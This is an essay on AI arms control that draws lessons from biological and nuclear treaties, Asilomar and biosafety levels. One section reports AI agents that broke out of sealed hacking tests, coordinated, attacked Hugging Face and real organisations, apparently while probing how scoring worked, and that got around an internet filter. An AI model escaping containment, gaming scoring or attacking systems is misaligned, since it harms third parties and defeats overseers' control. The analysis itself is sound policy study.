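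AI does score low on all four tests of distinguishability:

- Physical form. A trained model is a file of numbers whether it drafts letters or selects targets. Satellites can photograph a data centre but not what it computes.
- Development. Military and civilian models can share nearly all of their training. In 2024 researchers linked to the Chinese army described ChatBIT, an intelligence tool that they had built by adapting a small open-weight model, Meta's Llama, with about 100,000 records of military dialogue.
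- Deployment. Armed forces run some models on classified networks, which is a real difference, but one that outsiders can't see.
- Conversion. Retraining a model for a military task can take days, and some tasks need no retraining. A model that finds flaws in software so that programmers can fix them has also found them for an attacker.

Civilian integration is high, and military integration is rising. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI contracts worth up to $200 million each. That December it opened a website, GenAI.mil, to give its roughly three million staff access to a version of Google's Gemini. Actual spending may be lower than the contract limits, and much of the military's use of AI is for office work rather than combat. But office work still counts, because an inspector who examined an army's models could learn about its logistics, planning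 and intelligence.

On this evidence, AI belongs in the dead zone more clearly than biology does. Inspectors of an army's germ-weapons programme would have learned little about its tanks or aircraft, but inspectors of its AI systems might learn something about nearly everything it does. Comparing AI to biotechnology therefore understates how much inspections could expose.

These ratings treat AI as a single technology, but training a frontier model is very different from using one. Millions of people use AI, while the largest training runs take place in a few very large data centres. Volpe suggests that states facing a dead-zone technology control a narrower, more easily recognised part of it. His example is a 1987 agreement that restricted exports of drones able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres. These drones were large and recognisably military, so governments could monitor compliance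 without inspections. Smaller drones then took over the market, and by 2012 the limits covered only 7 per cent of drone systems.

Frontier training is an obvious candidate for the same treatment. It happens at only a few sites, but inspecting them could expose the weights and training methods that companies guard most closely. How much inspectors learn depends on what the agreement requires them to check. Inspectors who count chips and measure how heavily they are used learn much less than those who read the code.

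A treaty that limited every large training run, whoever carried it out, would also remove the need to tell military from civilian AI. Distinguishability measures how hard it is to separate those two categories, and negotiators can base a treaty on a different distinction. However, the limit would also stop or delay peaceful work.

Vaynman and Volpe prefer to restrict what states do with a technology instead of what they possess. Other governments can often see the effects of an attack even when they could never have found the weapon. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge that this means responding only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable for many military uses of AI, but it would not satisfy people who want a treaty because they fear a catastrophe from which nobody could recover.

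### Counting material or judging purpose

Nuclear and biological law separate permitted from forbidden work in different ways. The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" of nuclear material as the amount at which it can't rule out a bomb. This is 8 kilograms for plutonium and, for highly enriched uranium, 25 kilograms of the isotope uranium-235. If a country diverts that much from a store of fresh material, the agency aims to find out within about a month.

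Inspectors use the significant quantity to decide how large a discrepancy to look for, and it does not legally limit what a country may own. Japan keeps more than 8 tonnes of separated plutonium on its own soil, over a thousand significant quantities. The NPT forbids Japan to have nuclear weapons but not the material for them, and Japan complies because inspectors can account for its plutonium.

In biology, the law relies much more directly on purpose. *The INTENT Framework*, by Bijl, Cürük and Ding, quotes the Biological Weapons Convention's definition, which covers any biological agent or toxin whose type or amount has "no justification for prophylactic, protective or other peaceful purposes". This rule, which lawyers call the general-purpose criterion, bans biological agents by purpose and quantity instead of by a list of substances. A laboratory may therefore keep anthrax to test a vaccine,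 but an army may not stockpile it for an attack.

Bijl and colleagues think this makes the treaty unusually durable. It will cover a pathogen designed with AI next year without amendment. But a hostile purpose is very hard to prove, and states disagree even about what the definition covers. After Cuba accused the United States in 1996 of dropping crop-eating insects from an aircraft, Denmark and the Netherlands argued that the convention did not apply to insects.

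The facts about an agent do not always reveal its purpose either. Another essay in *Disincentivizing Bioweapons* gives the example of botulinum toxin, which American law regulates as a dangerous agent and American companies produce for medicine and cosmetic treatment. How a rival government interprets this production depends largely on what it already believes about American intentions. American observers would probably be suspicious of the same production in Iran, even though many people travel there for cosmetic procedures.

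An agreement on AI could copy either approach. In simplified form, the central clauses might read:

- Compute threshold: "Each party shall declare every training run above 10²⁵ FLOP, admit inspectors to it, and account for all chips capable of carrying one out."
- Ban by purpose: "No party shall develop or keep an AI system of a type, or on a scale, that has no justification for peaceful purposes."

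The threshold has a precedent in the European Union's AI Act, which presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP poses a systemic risk. The Act gives the developer of such a model extra duties but does not ban the model.

Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, an open-weight model released in July 2024, shows how the two clauses would work. It has 405 billion parameters, or weights, and Meta trained it on 15.6 trillion tokens, which are fragments of text. Training takes roughly six operations per parameter for each token, so the total is:

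6 × (4.05 × 10¹¹) × (1.56 × 10¹³) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP

This is nearly four times the threshold, so Meta would have to declare the run and admit inspectors. The great advantage of counting compute is that the rule can be applied without evidence of Meta's intentions. But the count is a poor guide to danger. In December 2024 Meta released Llama 3.3 70B and said that it performed about as well on text as the larger model. Training its 70 billion parameters on some 15 trillion tokens took about 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which is below the threshold. The clause would therefore have treated two models of similar ability differently, though they were released within five months of each other. Such cases would become more common as the compute needed to reach a given ability falls.

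The threshold would also miss changes made to a model after its main training. Retraining the 405-billion-parameter model on another billion tokens of military text would take about 2.4 × 10²¹ FLOP, less than one ten-thousandth of the original run. The Llama model behind ChatBIT was so small that its entire training used less than 2 per cent of the threshold.

Under the ban by purpose, the same run looks peaceful. Meta built the model for conversation, programming and research, and its terms of use prohibited military applications. In November 2024 Meta opened its Llama models to American defence agencies and their contractors without changing the models' weights. An inspector who cleared the run in July would have approved a system that an army could use four months later. An inspector who reviewed it in November would have had to decide whether military planning was a "peaceful purpose".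 The BWC allows protective work, including defensive research by armed forces, so governments would surely demand a similar exception for AI. Meta's prohibition had also failed to restrain the Chinese researchers.

The general-purpose criterion would also be much weaker for AI. In biology, quantity can be evidence of purpose, because no hospital needs tonnes of anthrax. Extra compute is rarely evidence of a hostile purpose, since a larger model is usually better at peaceful work too. Almost any general model would have a peaceful justification, so the criterion would prohibit little beyond systems built specifically for attack.

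The clause would also miss accidents. Many people who want an agreement on frontier AI fear that developers will lose control of a system, which no developer intends. A company with peaceful aims could train such a system without breaking the clause, whereas the compute threshold would at least trigger an inspection if the training run was large enough.

Bijl and colleagues propose a way around the problem of proving intent in biology, and it could be adapted for AI. They would score a laboratory from 1 to 4 on technical risk, management oversight, negligence and openness to outsiders, where 4 is the most worrying. The average would place the laboratory in one of four tiers, and the worst tier could justify an investigation. This would cover carelessness as well as malice. But averaging could hide a serious danger. A laboratory that held a dangerous agent without good reason might score 4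 for technical risk but 1 for everything else, because its paperwork was in order and its managers welcomed auditors. Its average would be 1.75, which is better than the second-safest tier.

Bijl and colleagues also expect governments to fear that auditors will spy on their biotechnology companies. That fear would be greater in AI, because inspectors judging a model's purpose would want to see its training data, test results and records of any later retraining. A competitor could learn far more from these than from the number of chips in the building.

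## Civilian control and researchers who regulate themselves

Most of the secrets that inspectors could expose in AI belong to companies. Supporters of the biotechnology analogy think this makes AI more like the life sciences, where universities and firms do most of the work, than like the bomb, which a government built in secret. Biologists have also tried to police their own dangerous research since the 1970s, and AI companies have borrowed several of their methods.

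### Who owns the work

The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, which cost about $2 billion (about $36 billion at today's prices). Companies did much of the work. DuPont, for example, built and operated the plutonium plant at Hanford, but it followed government orders, and the government owned the plant and its output. In 1946 Congress banned private ownership of fissile material. It allowed companies to own reactors under federal licence from 1954 and to own the fuel from 1964.

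Nuclear power is also partly a private industry. Private utilities own several of Japan's nuclear power stations, and IAEA inspectors still visit them. Private ownership doesn't rule out inspection, but it helped that the law already required a licence when companies entered the nuclear industry. By contrast, AI companies grew very large before governments had written any comparable rules.

The life sciences were never a government monopoly. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's medical research agency, spends a little under $50 billion a year, much of it on grants to universities and hospitals. American drug companies spend roughly twice as much on their own research.

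Frontier AI is even more private. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Tom's Hardware report on their plans after the first quarter. Not all of that is for AI, but it is about 20 times the cost of the Manhattan Project in today's money. The four Pentagon contracts of July 2025, together worth up to $800 million, equal about 0.1 per cent of the companies' planned spending.

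Investors and customers supply most of the money for AI development. When OpenAI reorganised in October 2025, Microsoft held about 27 per cent of the company, OpenAI's non-profit foundation about 26 per cent, and employees and other investors the rest. Alphabet owns Google DeepMind, and both Amazon and Google have large stakes in Anthropic. Some investors are state funds, such as Abu Dhabi's MGX, which has invested in OpenAI. But a minority shareholding gives a government far less control than the US Army had over DuPont during the Manhattan Project.

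Civilians therefore dominate AI even more than they dominate biology. But when biologists first tried to regulate themselves, most of their funding came from the government, which could attach conditions to it.

### Asilomar and the conditions on a grant

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in some animals, into the bacterium *E. coli*. This was an early example of recombinant DNA work, which joins genetic material from different organisms. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how the course's teacher, Robert Pollack, objected that *E. coli* lives in the human gut and might spread a cancer-causing gene, and Mertz gave up the experiment.

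By 1973 other researchers had made the technique much easier. In July 1974 a committee led by Berg published a letter that asked scientists everywhere to put off two kinds of experiment. One kind gave bacteria a new ability to make toxins or resist antibiotics. The other joined DNA from animal viruses to DNA that copies itself inside bacteria. Nobody could enforce the request, and many scientists disliked it. Even so, everyone complied, according to Grace's *The Asilomar Conference* (2015), a case study for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

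The pause lasted seven months. In February 1975 about 150 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide how the work could resume. They sorted experiments by estimated risk and matched each class with precautions. These included physical barriers, such as sealed cabinets and controlled airflow, and biological ones, such as weakened bacteria unlikely to survive outside a laboratory. The participants judged a few experiments too dangerous to do.

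David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the Asilomar meeting by excluding both human genetic engineering and military uses of recombinant DNA from discussion. The Biological Weapons Convention took effect a month later. Asilomar was about accidents by well-meaning researchers, so its success is weak evidence of whether scientists could restrain a weapons programme.

In June 1976 the NIH turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines and made compliance a condition of its grants. Because the agency funded most of this kind of research, nearly every academic biologist had to obey. Other federal agencies then imposed the same rules on the researchers they funded, according to the Congressional Research Service (1982).

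The NIH funded research but had no general power to regulate laboratories, so it could not impose the rules on companies that took no federal money. Only Congress could extend the rules to them. A federal committee recommended legislation in 1977, and Senator Edward Kennedy introduced the administration's bill, but no such bill became law. Many scientists opposed legislation, and the early experiments had revealed no new hazard. Berg also thought the prospect of commercial products made people less interested in restricting the research.

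Local government had more success. In February 1977 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, home to Harvard and MIT, passed an ordinance with standards that Time's *Doomsday* called only slightly stricter than the NIH's. Because it was a law, it applied regardless of who funded the research.

Most companies followed the NIH guidelines anyway. Grace finds that companies took the guidelines more seriously than most universities did, because companies were under social pressure and had more money to spend on safety. Some of her evidence comes from interviews with Berg and Baltimore, who had organised the conference and so had reason to remember it favourably.

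Yi's account is less flattering. Stanford applied for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, and one of the inventors, Herbert Boyer, co-founded the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976. In early 1977, researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, were racing to clone the insulin gene. One of them used a plasmid, a small ring of DNA that carries genes into bacteria, before the NIH had certified it. The team discovered the breach on 4 February but kept working with the resulting bacteria before eventually destroying them.

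The guidelines bound that university laboratory but not Genentech. Boyer still wanted to avoid the high-containment laboratory they required for cloning human DNA, so the company built genes from chemicals instead. The rules on natural DNA were strict because it might carry unknown and dangerous fragments, so Genentech's method probably reduced the risk as well as the paperwork. Stanford suggested that its patent could also help with safety, since the university could require companies that licensed the technique to follow the guidelines, but Yi finds little evidence that this regulated anyone effectively.

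Grace concludes that the hazards the scientists feared were almost non-existent, so it is impossible to know how well the system would have coped with a serious danger. The weakened bacteria also turned out to be hardier than their designers had believed.

### From accidents to misuse

After anthrax letters killed five Americans in 2001, the government paid more attention to research that others could misuse. In 2004 a committee of the US National Academies, led by the geneticist Gerald Fink, listed seven kinds of experiment that deserved review before they began, such as making a vaccine ineffective or a pathogen easier to spread. The Fink report recommended that scientists and their institutions do most of the reviewing, with advice from a national board. The government created the board but did not yet require advance review.

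This omission mattered in 2011. Two teams with NIH funding, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, had altered H5N1 bird flu so that it spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as people do. More than half of the people with confirmed H5N1 infections had died, but the natural virus rarely passed from one person to another. The advisory board saw the work only when the teams were ready to publish it.

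In December 2011 the board asked the journals *Science* and *Nature* to leave out the details that would let others repeat the experiments. Flu researchers agreed to stop such work for 60 days, and the pause eventually lasted a year. But officials found no practical way to give the details only to the scientists and health agencies that needed them. The board reversed its advice in March 2012, unanimously on a revised version of Kawaoka's paper and by 12 votes to 6 on Fouchier's. Both papers appeared that year. The Dutch government had made Fouchier obtain an export licence first, a legal requirement that applied regardless of who had funded him.

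Accidents led to the next restriction. In 2014 the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention sent anthrax that its staff wrongly believed was dead to laboratories not equipped to handle it safely. It also found that it had shipped a flu sample contaminated with H5N1. That October the White House stopped new funding for experiments likely to make influenza, SARS or MERS more dangerous, and asked researchers with other funding to stop voluntarily. It lifted the pause in December 2017, when the health department began to review such proposals individually. Baskin, Gatter and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Regulation of Science*, acknowledge that these events seem to show that scientists cannot regulate themselves, but they think the first NIH guidelines prove that self-regulation is feasible.

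In 2024 the US government combined its separate rules on dual-use research and enhanced pathogens into one policy. According to the Congressional Research Service, the policy was due to take effect on 6 May 2025. The day before, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 120 days. His order also targeted "dangerous gain-of-function" research, meaning work that makes a biological agent more dangerous. Officials missed the deadline, and Reason (2025) reported that critics of this research feared the administration would never impose meaningful restrictions.

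The replacement, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), finally appeared in July 2026. It bans federal funding for work that could seriously harm society by producing any of seven outcomes, such as making an agent more transmissible. Wain-Hobson (2026), in *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, notes that most of the seven come from the Fink report and that the ban covers experiments like Fouchier's and Kawaoka's. An independent body must review borderline proposals. Violators can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. The policy also keeps the 2025 order's suspension of potentially dangerous work in force until agencies have issued detailed guidance and set up the reviews.

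The new policy covers more private research than the original NIH guidelines did. An institution that takes any federal money for the life sciences must assess all its work in the field, including work funded by others, and report the risky part every year. But the policy only "strongly" encourages institutions with no federal money to do the same, so the gap that Congress left in 1977 remains. According to a footnote, stopping all such research in the United States would take a new statute.

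The policy also leaves out most work done on computers. Researchers may use software to design a new biological agent unless the project involves a country, institution or person that the government has listed as a concern. The restrictions apply if they plan to make the agent in a laboratory. The White House will convene officials to monitor developments that combine AI and biology, but it has not yet restricted such work.

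### What AI companies borrowed

In January 2017 the Future of Life Institute held a conference on AI at Asilomar. Participants adopted 23 principles, each with the support of at least 90 per cent of those who voted on it. One is that developers should cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety, and another is that an arms race in lethal autonomous weapons should be avoided. Participants at the 1975 meeting had specified precautions for each class of experiment, which the NIH could make compulsory. The 2017 principles are too general to enforce in this way, and no major funder made them a condition of funding.

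The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter calling for a six-month pause was closer to Berg's letter of 1974, but no leading company paused. In 1974, Berg and other leaders of the field wanted to do the experiments they were asking colleagues to stop. Elon Musk signed the 2023 letter and announced his own AI company, xAI, less than four months later.

OpenAI also cited biology's debate about publication in *Better Language Models and Their Implications* (2019), when it withheld the full version of GPT-2, a program that generated text. It released progressively larger versions over nine months while it looked for signs of misuse. In August 2019, before OpenAI released the full version, two recent graduates published their own copy, trained with about $50,000 worth of computing.

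Staged release resembles the H5N1 board's first recommendation, but an AI company that keeps its model's weights private can give some users more access than others and withdraw that access later, which the journals could not do. OpenAI set different levels of access for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The public version refused advanced hacking requests, and Axios reported that only a small group of testers would get the model's full abilities.

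AI researchers and developers have borrowed most directly from biosafety levels, the four grades of precaution that laboratories use for dangerous organisms. Starace, Baumgaertner and Soule (2026), in *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, propose a similar scale for research on deceptive AI. They approve of how biosafety levels depend on what an organism can do, regardless of what the researcher intends. Anthropic had already adapted the idea in its 2023 Responsible Scaling Policy, which introduced AI Safety Levels.

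| Level | Organisms at this biosafety level | AI systems at this level in Anthropic's 2023 policy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not known to cause disease in healthy adults | No meaningful risk of catastrophe, such as a chess program |
| 2 | Cause moderate disease | Early signs of dangerous abilities, but little practical help to an attacker |
| 3 | Can cause serious or fatal disease if inhaled | Substantially higher risk of catastrophic misuse, or some ability to act autonomously |
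| 4 | High risk of life-threatening disease, often with no treatment | Left for later definition |

The precautions become stricter at each level. Level 3 requires stronger protection against theft of the weights and misuse by customers. Anthropic first applied Level 3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4, because the company could no longer rule out that the model would help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons.

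A microbiologist usually knows roughly what an organism can do before choosing a laboratory for it, although gain-of-function research is an exception. An AI developer, by contrast, has to train a model before testing what it can do, so the precautions during training depend on a forecast of its abilities.

Biosafety levels and Anthropic's AI safety levels also differ in who sets and enforces them. Two federal health agencies publish the American biosafety manual, and the law requires laboratories that handle the most dangerous pathogens to register and accept inspection. Anthropic wrote its own levels, judged its own models against them, and could change the policy at any time.

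In February 2026 Anthropic released a new version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which centres on Risk Reports and roadmaps for future safety work. Anthropic still tests its models against stated thresholds. In June, for example, it published its judgement that Claude Mythos 5 had not crossed the threshold for helping to create novel chemical or biological weapons. But in the new version it dropped its earlier promise to pause development if its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor reported that Anthropic would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

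Anthropic faces a real problem, because a company that stops alone may let a less careful one take the lead. But few people would trust a biosafety rule that lapsed whenever a rival laboratory was close behind.

Company policies now have some legal force. Since January 2026, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act has required the largest developers to publish a safety framework, follow it, and report critical safety incidents. Unlike the NIH guidelines, the law applies to private companies regardless of who funds them. But each company largely decides how strict its framework is, and can weaken it if it publishes the change and explains why.

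### How far an escaped agent resembles an escaped virus

Developers often test AI agents, systems that carry out long tasks using software tools, by setting them hacking problems inside a sealed-off computer environment. In July 2026 OpenAI agents broke out of one of these tests and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open-weight models. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, investigated and published its findings in August. About 1,200 agents that should have had no contact had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to find out how the test's scoring system worked. OpenAI did not trace the attack to its own agents until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed it.

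Later that month Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during badly configured tests. According to Anadolu Agency, the tests dated back to April, and a malicious software package from Mythos 5 ran on 15 systems. In September an OpenAI agent in training got around a filter on its internet access and sent questions to an outside chatbot.

These failures of containment have much in common with laboratory accidents. Patrick and Barton (2024), in *Mitigating Risks from Gene Editing and Synthetic Biology*, say that hundreds of incidents occur in American laboratories each year. In one 2016 incident, a graduate student working alone on a vaccine for chikungunya, a virus spread by mosquitoes, pricked her finger with a needle. She reported it only after she had fallen ill and been diagnosed. In both fields, someone makes an ordinary mistake, the barrier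 turns out to be weaker than people thought, and outsiders depend on the laboratory to notice and report what happened. The AI tests also resemble gain-of-function research, since developers bring out a dangerous ability in order to study it.

The comparison is less useful for judging what the barrier has to withstand. A virus escapes through a leak or an error, whereas AI agents can look for weak points by trying one route after another and sharing what they find. An environment that would hold a passive program may therefore not hold them. Biosafety levels offer little guidance on this. Computer security is more relevant because its specialists already expect an intelligent opponent.

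An escaped virus can be much harder to stop than an AI agent. In 1978 smallpox escaped from a laboratory in Birmingham, England, and killed a photographer who worked in the same building. In 2004 SARS infected researchers at a laboratory in Beijing and spread to people outside, killing one. An AI agent needs chips to run, and a developer that controls those chips can switch it off. An agent that copied its own weights to outside computers would be much more like an escaped pathogen, but neither OpenAI nor Anthropic has reported that in these cases.

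Both companies stopped some of their work after the incidents. OpenAI suspended part of its training for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. Anthropic halted external hacking tests and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks. After the September incident, OpenAI announced a wider pause for its most capable models, and it later shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra. AI companies are clearly willing to pause sometimes. But unlike the biologists of 1974, who stopped together before any known accident, each company acted separately after something had gone wrong and decided for itself when to resume.

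### Which of Asilomar's advantages AI lacks

Grace thinks the support of funding bodies was plausibly quite important to Asilomar's success, although scientists observed the original moratorium without it. AI companies have no equivalent of the NIH. Investors could demand safety conditions, but they also profit if the companies move quickly. Governments can attach conditions to their contracts, but those contracts are too small a part of the companies' business to give governments the influence the NIH had over biologists.

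In Quartz's *What AI mavens can learn from a 1975 genetics conference*, Berg observes that most recombinant DNA researchers worked in public institutions and could meet and speak out, whereas most AI scientists work for private companies. Yi's history weakens this contrast, because Berg knew about Stanford's patent application before the conference and worried that publicity would disrupt the discussion of safety. But Genentech did not yet exist, and no large company depended on the experiments the scientists had stopped.

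The recombinant DNA moratorium also disrupted little research, because it covered only two kinds of experiment for seven months while other molecular biology went on. A halt to frontier training would interrupt the main business of companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic. They would more readily accept a narrower pause, such as Anthropic's suspension of only its riskier training environments.

The scientists at Asilomar could also see how to resume the experiments they had paused. They already had sealed laboratories and a plan to use weakened bacteria, so they could match each experiment with a precaution. AI developers have not agreed on what would make the next generation of models safe to train, and the escapes of 2026 cast doubt on the containment they already use.

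Fear of outside control also helped, because many participants expected Congress to regulate them if they didn't regulate themselves. On the last night a law professor, Roger Dworkin, frightened them with a talk about their legal liability if anyone was harmed, and they agreed on recommendations the next day. AI companies face some state laws and the European Union's AI Act, but in September 2026 the White House chose a voluntary accord over binding rules.

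Grace cites the astronomer Martin Rees, who suspects that voluntary agreement was easier in 1975 because the field was small. Many more people work on AI, but a pause may need fewer decisions because only a handful of companies can train a frontier model. In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called on the industry to coordinate the pace of development, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed. Both companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside them. But Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, and with so few companies involved, one company's refusal can be enough to keep the others racing.

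An international agreement could not rely on voluntary restraint. The governments that signed it would have to make their companies comply, probably against some resistance. Drug companies' worries about their trade secrets, for example, complicated the biological inspection talks that collapsed in 2001. Nuclear licensing is a better model for enforcing compliance than biology's funding rules, which have never fully covered private research. Licensing applies to private and public operators alike, and a company that refuses inspection can lose its right to operate.

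## How the Biological Weapons Convention works and why it has no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention leaves the licensing and inspection of laboratories to its members. Each government must stop people on its territory from making biological weapons, but no international body checks whether it does so or whether the government itself complies with the treaty.

### What members promise

The BWC has 15 articles. In Article I, members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or otherwise acquire biological agents or toxins beyond what the general-purpose criterion allows, or any weapons or equipment designed to deliver them. Article II gave members nine months after the treaty took effect to destroy what they had or turn it to peaceful use. Article III forbids them to transfer banned items to anyone or help others make them, and Article IV requires them to enforce the ban at home.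 Kiribati became the 189th member in May 2025 (Lele, 2025, *50 Years of the Biological Weapons Convention*).

In return, Article X promises members the fullest possible exchange of equipment, materials and knowledge for peaceful biology. This promise resembles the NPT's offer of nuclear power, but no agency exists to carry it out. Shearer, Vahey and colleagues, of Johns Hopkins University, note that each government can interpret the duty for itself. Some developing countries have complained for decades that richer members refuse export licences for things they need, and the dispute still delays work on verification.

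The BWC doesn't expressly ban the use of biological weapons, because the Geneva Protocol of 1925 had already done so. Members agreed in 1996 that the treaty covers use as well. It doesn't ban research. A British draft of 1969 would have prohibited research aimed at producing weapons, but the prohibitions in the final text begin with development, and members have never settled where research ends and development starts.

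### What a suspicious member can do

Article V commits members to consult one another about any problem, but it gives nobody the power to gather evidence on the spot. In 1997 Cuba became the first member to request a formal meeting of the whole membership, over its claim that an American aircraft had dropped crop-eating insects. The United States replied that the pilot had only released smoke to make his plane visible to a Cuban airliner. Members heard both sides in Geneva that August and asked a group of officials, led by a British ambassador, to study the evidence. In December the group reported that it could not reach a definite conclusion because the subject was technically complex and too much time had passed.

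A member can also complain to the UN Security Council under Article VI. The Council may investigate, and members promise to cooperate with any investigation. Russia was the first to make such a complaint, in October 2022, eight months after it invaded Ukraine. It accused the United States of running military biological work in Ukrainian laboratories and asked the Council to set up a commission of inquiry. Russia had already taken the charge to an Article V meeting, which ended without agreement. Russia and China voted for the proposal, the United States, Britain and France voted against, and the other ten members abstained. The proposal needed nine votes, so it would have failed even if the three opponents, which all hold vetoes, had abstained.

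Russia had produced little evidence, and the Council was probably right to reject its request for an inquiry. But Russia could veto an inquiry into its own conduct, however strong the evidence. The United States and China, the two leading AI powers, also have vetoes, so either could block an investigation of itself under an AI treaty that sent complaints to the Security Council.

Any UN member can get around the veto by asking the Secretary-General to investigate an alleged use of chemical or biological weapons. This is the only investigation that can't be vetoed, and its procedures date from the late 1980s. They cover only use, so they can't expose a secret programme whose weapons haven't been used. In October 2026 Russia, China, Iran and 15 other countries asked the Secretary-General to organise a review of the procedures, according to *Russia, 17 Countries Urge UN Chief to Update Chemical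 Weapons Probe Mechanism* (2026), a report from Sputnik, Russia's state news agency. Some revision is reasonable after 36 years, but a review could also give those governments a chance to limit these investigations.

The nuclear regime also depends on the Security Council to punish violations. But IAEA inspectors collect evidence before a case reaches the Council, and the agency's 35-member board can act by majority vote. In 2006 the board reported Iran to the Council by 27 votes to three. The BWC has no equivalent of the inspectors or the board.

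### Declarations that nobody checks

In 1986 members agreed to exchange yearly declarations, called confidence-building measures, on matters such as high-security laboratories and unusual outbreaks of disease. In 1991 they added biodefence programmes, vaccine plants and past weapons programmes. No one verifies the declarations, and the Soviet Union submitted its own while it was breaking the treaty.

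Many governments don't submit declarations at all. Georgetown Security Studies Review's *How Would an AI Verification System Work in the Biological Weapons Convention?* cites official figures for 2025, when 113 members submitted declarations and 74 of them restricted access to theirs. The public can read the other 39, about one for every five members of the convention.

The members meet at a review conference roughly every five years to examine how the treaty is working and agree on any changes to how they carry it out. They act by consensus, so a single objection can block a decision. Between conferences, the treaty depends on the Implementation Support Unit, a Geneva office that members created in 2006 with a staff of three. They added a fourth post in 2022, and the United Nations' *Secretary-General Welcomes Outcome Document for Biological Weapons Convention’s Ninth Review Conference*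 describes the unit as "modestly reinforced". The unit and the treaty's meetings together cost roughly $2 million a year. The IAEA has about 2,500 staff and a regular budget of more than €400 million. It spends over a third of that budget on verification, which is many times what BWC members spend on their entire treaty.

The Carnegie Endowment calls the BWC a "gentleman's agreement with diplomatic trappings". Richard Guthrie, who has reported on the treaty's meetings for two decades, gives it more credit in CBW Events' *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026). He argues that biological weapons never became as widespread as many people feared and that the treaty played a major part in this. The ban probably made such weapons less respectable. But they were also hard to make and of doubtful use in battle, so it's difficult to know how many governments would have built them without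 the ban.

### Why the drafters left inspection out

In August 1968 Britain proposed that governments deal with biological weapons separately from chemical ones. Britain accepted in its paper that verification, as disarmament negotiators normally used the word, was not possible, because weapons work looked too much like medical work. It still thought a ban was worth having, provided somebody investigated complaints, and its 1969 draft treaty called for the UN Secretary-General to investigate alleged attacks. The Soviet Union had long treated foreign inspectors as spies, and nobody expected it to admit them to its laboratories. The text that the two superpowers agreed in 1971 did not include even the Secretary-General's role.

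The United States accepted these terms because it had little to lose. President Nixon had renounced biological weapons in November 1969, after his officials judged that such weapons added little to a military that already had nuclear arms.

The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 helps in weighing these explanations. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to restrict nuclear tests but could not agree on how many inspections to allow, and without inspections an underground test might be mistaken for an earthquake. They banned tests in the air, in space and under water, which each could detect from a distance, and went on testing underground. They refused to ban what they couldn't check when the weapon mattered to them, but they banned biological weapons without checks because they thought a rival would gain little by cheating.

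The major powers value AI far more than germ weapons. If they can't agree on how to verify limits on AI, the test ban suggests that they will leave the disputed activity unlimited rather than ban it on trust, as the BWC did with germ weapons.

### Twenty-one ways to check

By 1991 the Cold War was ending and negotiators were close to finishing a chemical weapons treaty with its own inspectors. BWC members asked a group of government experts, known as VEREX, whether verification was scientifically and technically feasible.

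VEREX examined 21 measures in 1992 and 1993. Some, such as satellite photography and monitoring what a country's scientists publish, need no access to a site. Others, including interviews, audits, sampling and continuous monitoring, require people or instruments inside the building. The experts found that no single measure could reliably distinguish forbidden from permitted work, but that several together could be useful. If a government declared that a plant made animal vaccine, for example, an inspector could compare the size of its fermenters with its sales, ask the staff what they produced last month, and take a sample to see whether the organism matched the records. To hide forbidden work, the government would have to make all of this evidence consistent.

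In 1968 Britain asked whether inspectors could establish that a country had no weapons programme. VEREX applied a lower standard, asking whether inspectors could make a programme harder to hide. Much of the later argument was about which standard a biological inspectorate had to meet.

Inspections in Iraq supported the experts. After the Gulf War of 1991, the Security Council made Iraq accept UN inspectors. They found that it had imported nearly 40 tonnes of growth medium, the nutrient in which laboratories culture bacteria, of which its hospitals could have used only a tiny fraction. In July 1995 Iraq admitted that it had produced biological agents for weapons, and after a senior official defected the next month, it admitted filling bombs and missile warheads with them. Counting an ordinary input had helped to expose a biological programme, much as counting uranium can expose a nuclear one.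 But it took four years, and the inspectors could go almost anywhere. Iraq had to allow this because it had lost a war, and no government would accept such inspections voluntarily.

### What the draft protocol would have required

A special conference in 1994 created the Ad Hoc Group, open to all members, to negotiate a legally binding addition to the treaty. The group began work in January 1995. President Clinton called for a new international inspection system in his 1998 State of the Union address, but officials in his government disagreed about how intrusive it should be. In March 2001 the group's Hungarian chairman, Tibor Tóth, proposed a compromise text of about 200 pages.

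The draft protocol would have required annual declarations for the sites most relevant to weapons. A permanent organisation would have sent small teams to some of these sites, chosen at random, for up to two days and with about two weeks' notice. The host government could limit what visitors saw to protect secrets. If a declaration seemed wrong or incomplete, the organisation could ask for an explanation and seek a visit. Any member could also request an investigation of a suspicious facility, even an undeclared one. The investigation would go ahead if a majority of the executive council voted for it, so no single country could veto it.

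| | BWC today | Draft protocol of 2001 | IAEA safeguards in states without nuclear weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Declarations | Voluntary | Compulsory for biodefence programmes, high-containment laboratories and some production plants | Compulsory for nuclear material |
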